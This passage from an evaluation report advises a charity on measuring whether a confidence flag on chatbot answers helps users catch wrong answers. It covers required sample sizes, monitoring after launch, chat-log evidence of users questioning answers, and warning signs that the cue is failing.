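Detecting a fall of 3.5 points instead of 7 would take about four times as many people, and the gap between the real flag and the random one could easily be that small. Showing that people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones is also harder, because the acceptance rate for right answers also varies by chance. If that rate stayed at 75%, each group would need about 1,400 independent judgments of right answers and 1,400 of wrong ones. In practice it could need somewhat fewer, because a person who accepts almost everything raises both acceptance rates, so their effect on the difference partly cancels out.

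### Watching what users do

Test participants know they are being studied, so the charity should keep measuring after launch. It could leave the flag out of a small random share of conversations for comparison, and have advisers grade a sample of answers every month. It should also recheck the estimate whenever the model changes. When Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used one model's track record to judge another's answers, the AUC fell by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six tests.

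Chat logs can show whether users question the answers. In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, requests for support and disputes were each about 23% more common, relative to carrying on without question, after answers that suggested checking than after answers that didn't. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some users read such prompts.

However, answers often give users no source to check. In the same conversations, among answers that received a relevant reply from the user, 32% used words suggesting outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.3% included a written-out web address. A flag that advises users to check an answer should therefore include a link.

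In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 71% of the answers, compared with 29% across all conversations. A few conversations like these could raise the average even if most users ignored the flag, so the charity should count by conversation as well as by reply. Automatic labels also need checking. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the requests and disputes that Biswas and Lin's software identified, but nobody measured how many it missed. Their logs don't include clicks on sources, but the charity could record these itself.

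Several signs would suggest that the cue is failing:

- Answers labelled 95% are right much less often than that, or nearly all answers fall into one band.
- People accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, by about the same amount.
- A flag placed at random works as well as one based on the estimate.
- Trust ratings rise, but people accept just as many wrong answers.
- People stop checking answers that have no flag, and accept more of the wrong ones among them.
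- People check flagged answers less and less as the weeks go by.
- Only people who already checked carefully benefit.
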